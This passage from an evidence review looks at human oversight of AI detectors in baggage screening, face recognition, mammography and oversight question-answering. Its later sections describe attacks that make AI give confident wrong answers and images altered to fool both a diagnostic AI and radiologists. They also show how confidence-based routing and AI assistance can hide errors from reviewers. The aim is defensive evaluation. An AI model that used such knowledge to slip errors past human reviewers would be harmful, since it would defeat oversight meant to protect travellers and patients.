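| Graded | Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Graded | Safe | 57 | 2% |

The graded format marks 16 bags as doubtful, and nearly a third of them contain a threat. A screener who followed the detector on the other 84 and studied those 16 closely should do better than one who has only a plain alarm.

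With a detector that was right 90% of the time, participants did worse with the graded alarm (d′ of 1.87) than with the plain one (about 2.8). The detector alone scored 2.56. With detectors that were right 70% or 80% of the time, the two formats didn't differ reliably. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable detectors and plain alarms suit more reliable ones, perhaps because the graded alarm's extra messages confuse people who could simply follow the advice.

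This experiment is far too small to support that conclusion. Its 18 participants, all graduate students, were split into three groups of six, and each group used a detector of a different reliability. The surprising result at 90% reliability therefore comes from only six people, and one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced much of it.

The exclusions are also a problem. Zhou recruited 21 students and dropped one for being less accurate than the detector, although this was one of the outcomes the study was meant to measure. The paper doesn't explain why the sample then fell from 20 to 18. A test with several hundred professional screeners and rarer threats could easily give a different result.

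Some evidence from outside baggage screening also suggests that people make poor use of a detector's confidence. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020), an aid with a d′ of 3 gave people a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People's performance was close to that of the least efficient models, and they combined the aid's advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence improves joint decisions about photographs, but in that study a statistical model combined the judgements. The information in a graded alarm is therefore useful, but people may not be the best at using it.

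Zhou also tested a format the paper calls an automated decision, but it works the opposite way from automated decisions in European airports. The system hid the bags it judged safe, and participants checked only the rest, much as in an alarm-only lane. At 90% reliability, this hides three of every 30 threats from the screener. Zhou didn't score detection in this format. At 90% reliability, participants gave it the highest trust ratings of the three formats, but only one of the five trust measures differed reliably, and trust would be weak evidence of accuracy. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners' trust in the detector had no reliable relationship with how often they followed it.

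### What automated decisions gain and cost

The most direct evidence for automated decisions comes from Hättenschwiler and colleagues, who compared them with on-screen alarm resolution. Automated decisions led to better detection of explosives than on-screen resolution or no detector, with slightly more false alarms.

The rates from the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues give an idea of the size of the trade-off. Suppose every alarmed bag had gone to a further search, and screeners had judged the other bags exactly as they did in the test:

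| Images | Who decides on alarms | Bombs stopped | Harmless bags stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Screener | 53.5% | 9.4% | 1.40 |
| Easier | Detector | 85.0% | 18.2% | 1.94 |
| Harder | Screener | 39.0% | 3.5% | 1.53 |
| Harder | Detector | 79.5% | 12.8% | 1.96 |

Automated decisions would stop 30 to 40 more of every 100 bombs, but would also lead to searches of about nine more of every 100 harmless bags. Sensitivity, the ability to tell bombs from harmless bags, also rises, so the gain doesn't come only from a lower threshold for searching a bag.

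These figures assume that screeners search unmarked bags just as carefully when they can't cancel alarms. This assumption hardly matters for bombs, because even if screeners found none of the unmarked ones, the detector's own 75% would still be higher than both results with AI advice. But an explosives detector isn't designed to find guns and knives. If automated decisions made screeners less attentive, they would probably miss more of those weapons, which the calculation doesn't cover.

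The cost in searches depends mainly on the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose that, when screeners may cancel alarms, they uphold half of the correct ones and a tenth of the false ones, roughly as in the 2022 experiment. Take 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a simulated explosive:

| Detector | Extra explosives stopped by automated decisions | Extra searches of harmless bags | Searches per extra explosive |
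|---|---|---|---|
| 86% hits, 20% false alarms | 43 | 1,782 | 41 |
| 80% hits, 5% false alarms | 40 | 446 | 11 |

The second detector gives almost the same security benefit with a quarter of the searches. Because real bombs are so rare, either detector would lead to vastly more searches per bomb in practice. Whether those searches are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bomb would do.

Searches also slow the queue. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, a University of Basel thesis, reports a computer simulation in which checkpoints handled fewer bags as the detector's false alarm rate rose. Resolving alarms faster and having screeners who raised few false alarms themselves made up for some of the loss. An airport with an older detector may therefore have a reasonable case for letting screeners cancel alarms, but that case weakens as the detector's false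 alarm rate falls.

There is much less evidence about weapons, for which European rules still leave the decision to the screener. The large experiments with professionals all simulated explosives detectors. The 2019 comparison of professionals with students did offer advice about guns and knives, but to only 15 professionals, three of whom chose to work without it. AI advice could help more with weapons than with explosives, because a screener who looks closely at a marked knife can often recognise it.

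Better evidence may come from Switzerland, where airports are introducing software that detects prohibited items. According to FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks*, a team led by Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger is supporting the rollout and studying how well the software works, how screeners interact with it and what training they need.

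## Whether human review catches the errors an adversary causes

One reason to leave the final decision with a screener is that a person may notice when someone has fooled the detector. No published baggage study seems to have tested this by giving people the output of a deliberately fooled detector.

The gap extends well beyond baggage screening. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, filtered a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI systems, published from 2021 to 2025, and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use those systems. They filtered by keyword and text similarity, so they may have missed a few. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other tasks, such as comparing faces, reading mammograms and checking written answers.

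### Planted errors in a baggage task

In the closest baggage experiment, the researchers planted the errors. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 280 members of the public screened 39 X-ray images with AI advice. The advice was right for the first 12 bags, wrong for the next three and right for the last 24. The three errors were false alarms for some participants and misses for others. Participants could accept the advice, reject it, or open the bag, which revealed its contents but delayed them by ten seconds.

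In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 121 participants, people mostly noticed the AI's errors. The odds of agreeing with the AI were about 73 times as high for the first 12 bags as for the three with wrong advice. But the researchers had planted the errors on easy images so that untrained people could recognise them. The result is therefore most relevant to attacks that fool the software but leave the screener with a clear image.

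Three obvious errors in a row are also easier to notice than one. In a pilot study, people agreed with the AI less after three consecutive errors than after one. An attacker may need only one error, so the screener would have no pattern to notice.

People who had seen the AI miss threats later agreed with it more often than people who had seen it raise false alarms, and rated it as less harmful, although a missed threat is more serious. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because false alarms came with a visual explanation that exposed the mistake, while misses came with only a line of text.

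People rating detection software for automatic trains cared a great deal about the consequences of a miss. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) asked participants to rate software that marked anyone near a railway track. The position of those people relative to the track affected the ratings most, even though the instructions said that the software couldn't take this into account. The participants could see everyone the software had missed, whereas a screener often can't see the threats a detector has missed. An airport that wants to know whether its detector is under attack should therefore count errors in tests instead of relying on screeners' impressions.

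### Lookalike faces and strict thresholds

Face recognition provides better evidence on errors that are hard for people to spot. The software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match is a reported match between photographs of two different people.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how many false matches from four commercial algorithms untrained people could catch. Each of the 801 reviewers judged 12 pairs of photographs from one algorithm, nine false matches and three genuine ones. The false matches came from three ranges of similarity score, which correspond to increasingly strict security settings. Reviewers didn't see the algorithm's decision.

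| How often the algorithm matches two strangers | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle percentage is calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion. Review helped at every setting, since reviewers still rejected 79% of false matches at the strictest one. But the share they accepted more than doubled.

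The criterion also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues describe as a less conservative response to the harder pairs. Reviewers probably didn't change their standard, because they saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which setting each came from. The same genuine pairs count in all three rows, so accepting more false matches automatically lowers the calculated criterion. A simpler explanation is that the two people in these pairs looked more alike.

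A stricter threshold has this effect because it removes some kinds of error more than others. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 false matches. In 900 of them the two people look clearly different, and reviewers accept 5% of these. The other 100 are lookalikes, and reviewers accept 40%. Reviewers therefore accept 85 of the 1,000 false matches, or 8.5%. A stricter threshold then removes 95% of the clearly different pairs but only 60% of the lookalikes, leaving 45 clearly different pairs and 40 lookalikes. Reviewers accept about 18 of these 85 remaining false matches, or 21%. They compare faces as well as before, but the algorithm has already removed most of the errors they were good at catching.

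This happens only if the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of faces that look more alike to people. If the algorithm relied on features that people ignore, a stricter threshold would remove easy and hard pairs in equal proportion, and reviewers would catch the same share of errors as before.

A stricter setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, an algorithm set to match one in 1,000 makes 1,000 false matches, and about 88 would get past a reviewer at the rates in the table. At one in 100,000, it makes only ten, and two or three would get past. The true numbers getting past reviewers are probably lower, because Edakoth and colleagues tested the highest-scoring false matches in each range. But it is risky to assume that reviewers will catch the same share at every setting. An impostor who had beaten the strict threshold would have roughly a one-in-five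 chance of also passing the reviewer, compared with about one in 12 at the loosest setting.

Review also introduced errors, because reviewers accepted only 67% of the genuine matches and so would have wrongly challenged a third of the people in them. These were the lowest-scoring genuine pairs, and three-quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw were false matches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". A reviewer at a border would probably make fewer such mistakes.

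The same selection could occur with baggage if a detector's score reflects how threatening an object looks to people. A stricter threshold would then leave mainly convincing false alarms, the kind that lowered students' accuracy in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues. If an airport instead lowered the threshold to catch more threats, those it still missed would be the ones that looked most harmless to the software, and perhaps to the screener. Nobody seems to have tested this second effect on baggage images.

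### How help can raise accuracy and hide errors

Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers judged without advice, but Shi and colleagues tested how an AI's help affects people's ability to correct it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets of oversight tasks, none of which involved screening images.

People worked alone or with one of two kinds of help. The first offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The second split the question into parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. The most common answer from three people counted as the human answer.

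| Result | Alone | Three possible answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | about 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The first figure in the bottom row is a range because each kind of help used a different AI model. Splitting the question into parts was the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy, but people corrected far fewer AI errors with either kind.

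Accuracy can rise while corrections fall because the AI is usually right. A small invented example shows how:

| | Questions | People right alone | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 66 |

With the AI's help, people give ten more right answers on cases the AI gets right and six fewer on cases it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by four points, but they correct only half as many of the AI's errors as they do without help. The bottom row shows only the rise in overall accuracy, so a reader who relied on it would miss the drop in corrected errors.

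Whether help pays off therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Let G be the rise in people's accuracy on questions the AI gets right, and L the fall on questions it gets wrong. If the AI is right on a share a of questions, help changes overall accuracy by

aG − (1 − a)L

which is positive only if a is greater than L / (G + L). In the invented example, G is about 14 percentage points and L is 20, so the AI must be right more than 58% of the time. From Shi and colleagues' figures, the break-even point is about 56% for splitting questions and 69% for offering several answers. The AI models were right on about 63–65% of questions, which explains why one kind of help raised accuracy slightly and the other lowered it.

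An adversary can push the AI below the break-even point. If an attack makes the AI wrong on every question it targets, a is zero and only the loss remains. If people reacted to the attacker's errors as they did to ordinary ones, they would then be right about 22% of the time with the AI's advice and 36% without it. They might react differently, since absurd errors like the ones Wang and colleagues planted are easier to notice. Still, good results on routine traffic don't show that advice is safe under attack, because routine traffic contains relatively few cases where advice does harm.

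The extra choices did little to help people avoid a wrong answer. In one dataset on deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another of its answers was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer the AI ranked first, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking. The AI's reasons for the wrong answer may have been persuasive, or the question may have been hard. In another dataset, when the AI split questions into parts, it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly checked its work.

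These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop in corrections. The team collected data for the three conditions in separate rounds, and its records don't show whether people were assigned at random. On two datasets, the AI answers used for scoring also came from models that could search the web, while the assistants people worked with could not, so the AI that helped a person may have given a different answer from the one used for scoring. But the drop was large with both kinds of help, and people's accuracy rose where the AI was right, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers.

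### When the image itself is false

An attack can also change the picture the reviewer sees. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used image-generating software to add signs of cancer to some mammograms and remove them from others. The altered images fooled a diagnostic AI in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly, including 42 of the 44 in which signs of cancer were removed.

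Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. After studying 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, they judged 440 new images.

| Radiologist | Altered images spotted before training | After | Real images recognised before training | After |
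|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The training had mixed effects. Radiologist 2 spotted more altered images but also rejected more real ones, and d′ fell from about 0.41 to 0.36, so this person had mostly become more inclined to call any image fake. Only radiologist 3 spotted clearly more altered images while recognising nearly all the real ones. Taking longer didn't seem to help, since the two slowest radiologists were also the least accurate overall.

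The radiologists had advantages that a screener wouldn't have. They knew to look for fakes, and half the images were altered, whereas an altered image at a checkpoint would be extremely rare. But they lacked the patient's history and earlier scans, which a radiologist at work can compare with the image. They also weren't asked for a diagnosis or shown the AI's answer, so the test didn't measure how often they would have repeated the AI's mistake.

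Before training, the radiologists failed to spot the alteration in 32–76% of the images from which the software had removed signs of cancer. If these misses were independent of whether the AI was fooled, roughly 31–73% of such images would both fool the AI and look genuine to the radiologist. A radiologist who believes such an image is genuine will presumably read it as healthy.

Examining an image more carefully is a poor defence against an attack that removes the evidence from it. At a checkpoint, the equivalent attack would be tampering with the scanner or its data. To counter it, the airport would need to secure the equipment, rescan the bag on another machine or search it by hand.

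### Explanations as a way to expose errors

A person who can see why the software gave an answer might recognize that the answer is wrong because the reason is bad. Two common kinds of explanation are heat maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the software, and similar images from its training.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, used unaltered photographs that a neural network had confidently misclassified. People can usually name the object in such photographs, but the 160 participants had to predict which of two labels the network had chosen, rather than correct its errors. When the network was wrong, the other label was the true one.

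The published statistical model gives a value x for each combination of photograph and explanation, which converts to a percentage as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

| Explanation | Errors on confusing photographs that people predicted | Correct answers that people expected to be wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 1.27 |
| Heat map | 49% | 5% | 1.58 |
| Examples | 35% | 12% | 0.82 |
| Both | 47% | 12% | 1.09 |

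Without an explanation, people predicted only about a quarter of the errors, fewer than they would have by guessing at random. They apparently assumed that the network would classify images as they did. Heat maps nearly doubled that share, probably because the highlighted areas were often odd. The d′ values, calculated from the percentages, suggest that heat maps made people better at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Examples made people more suspicious of the network whether it was right or wrong.

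Even the extra suspicion from heat maps could be a drawback with an accurate detector. If the detector gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong in this confusing way, heat maps would help a person predict about 12 more errors, but the person would also doubt roughly 25 more correct answers. That may be worthwhile if checking an answer takes little effort.

Wang and colleagues' baggage experiment also compared heat maps with examples, and its results were broadly similar. When the AI was wrong, people shown heat maps agreed with it less often and made more accurate decisions than people shown examples. The examples all came from the category the AI had chosen, so a harmless object marked as a knife appeared next to real knives, which may have made the mistake look reasonable. But over the whole task, neither kind of explanation made people reliably more accurate than no explanation.

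When a detector misses a threat, it marks nothing, so the screener has no heat map to question. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people in this situation got only a sentence saying that the AI had found nothing that looked like a prohibited item. Explanations may therefore be more useful for rejecting false alarms than for catching misses, which are the errors an attacker usually wants. Neither study tested whether an attacker could also make the explanation misleading.

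### Judging before seeing the advice

Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but they didn't test this. Edakoth and colleagues' results show what people can catch when they judge independently, but no group in the study saw the algorithm's answer, so the results can't show how much judging independently helped. Boskemper and colleagues varied the timing of advice in their baggage experiments, but they didn't test having people record a verdict before seeing the advice either.

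How the checkpoint uses the screener's first verdict may matter more than the order. If screeners can freely revise that verdict after seeing the detector's output, they can still drop a correct suspicion. Under a stricter rule, a bag would go to further search if the screener's first verdict was "threat", even if the detector found nothing and the screener changed their mind. The detector's output could then add searches but not cancel them. This rule would cause more false alarms, and it wouldn't help with bags that the screener first judged harmless.

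Another option is to give people evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict. At a checkpoint, software might show a dense area more clearly without indicating whether it contains a threat. The result is encouraging, but the study used written claims that people could check against sources.

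The In-Mind article on human oversight suggested a cheaper method, which is to call in a person only when the AI is unsure. This could fail badly against an adversary, because many attacks make software give wrong answers with high confidence. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that routing questions by confidence may keep these errors away from human reviewers. An airport that used this method would also need to send screeners a random sample of the cases in which the AI was confident.

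### Choosing a detector whose errors people can catch

In the face-recognition study, how often reviewers caught an error depended on which algorithm had made it, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate. At the strictest setting, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them.

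At these rates, a less accurate algorithm can leave fewer false matches after human review. If one algorithm makes 100 false matches and reviewers accept 29% of them, 29 remain, whereas an algorithm that makes 130 leaves about 22 if reviewers accept only 17%.

The evidence for differences between algorithms is limited by the small number of image pairs tested. About 200 of the 801 reviewers judged each algorithm's errors, but they all saw the same three false matches from each setting. One unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could therefore account for much of the difference. Choosing algorithms by how easily people catch their errors remains a proposal until a test with hundreds of pairs per algorithm shows whether such differences exist.

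Airports could adapt the method to baggage detectors. They would run each candidate detector on the same bags, collect images of the threats it missed, mix them with images of harmless bags, and have screeners judge them without the detector's advice. The best detector to use with human review would be the one with the fewest threats that both it and the screeners missed. To learn about attacks, airports would have to repeat the test on bags that their own testers had packed to defeat screening, because screeners who easily catch a detector's routine errors could still miss the same concealed items it does.
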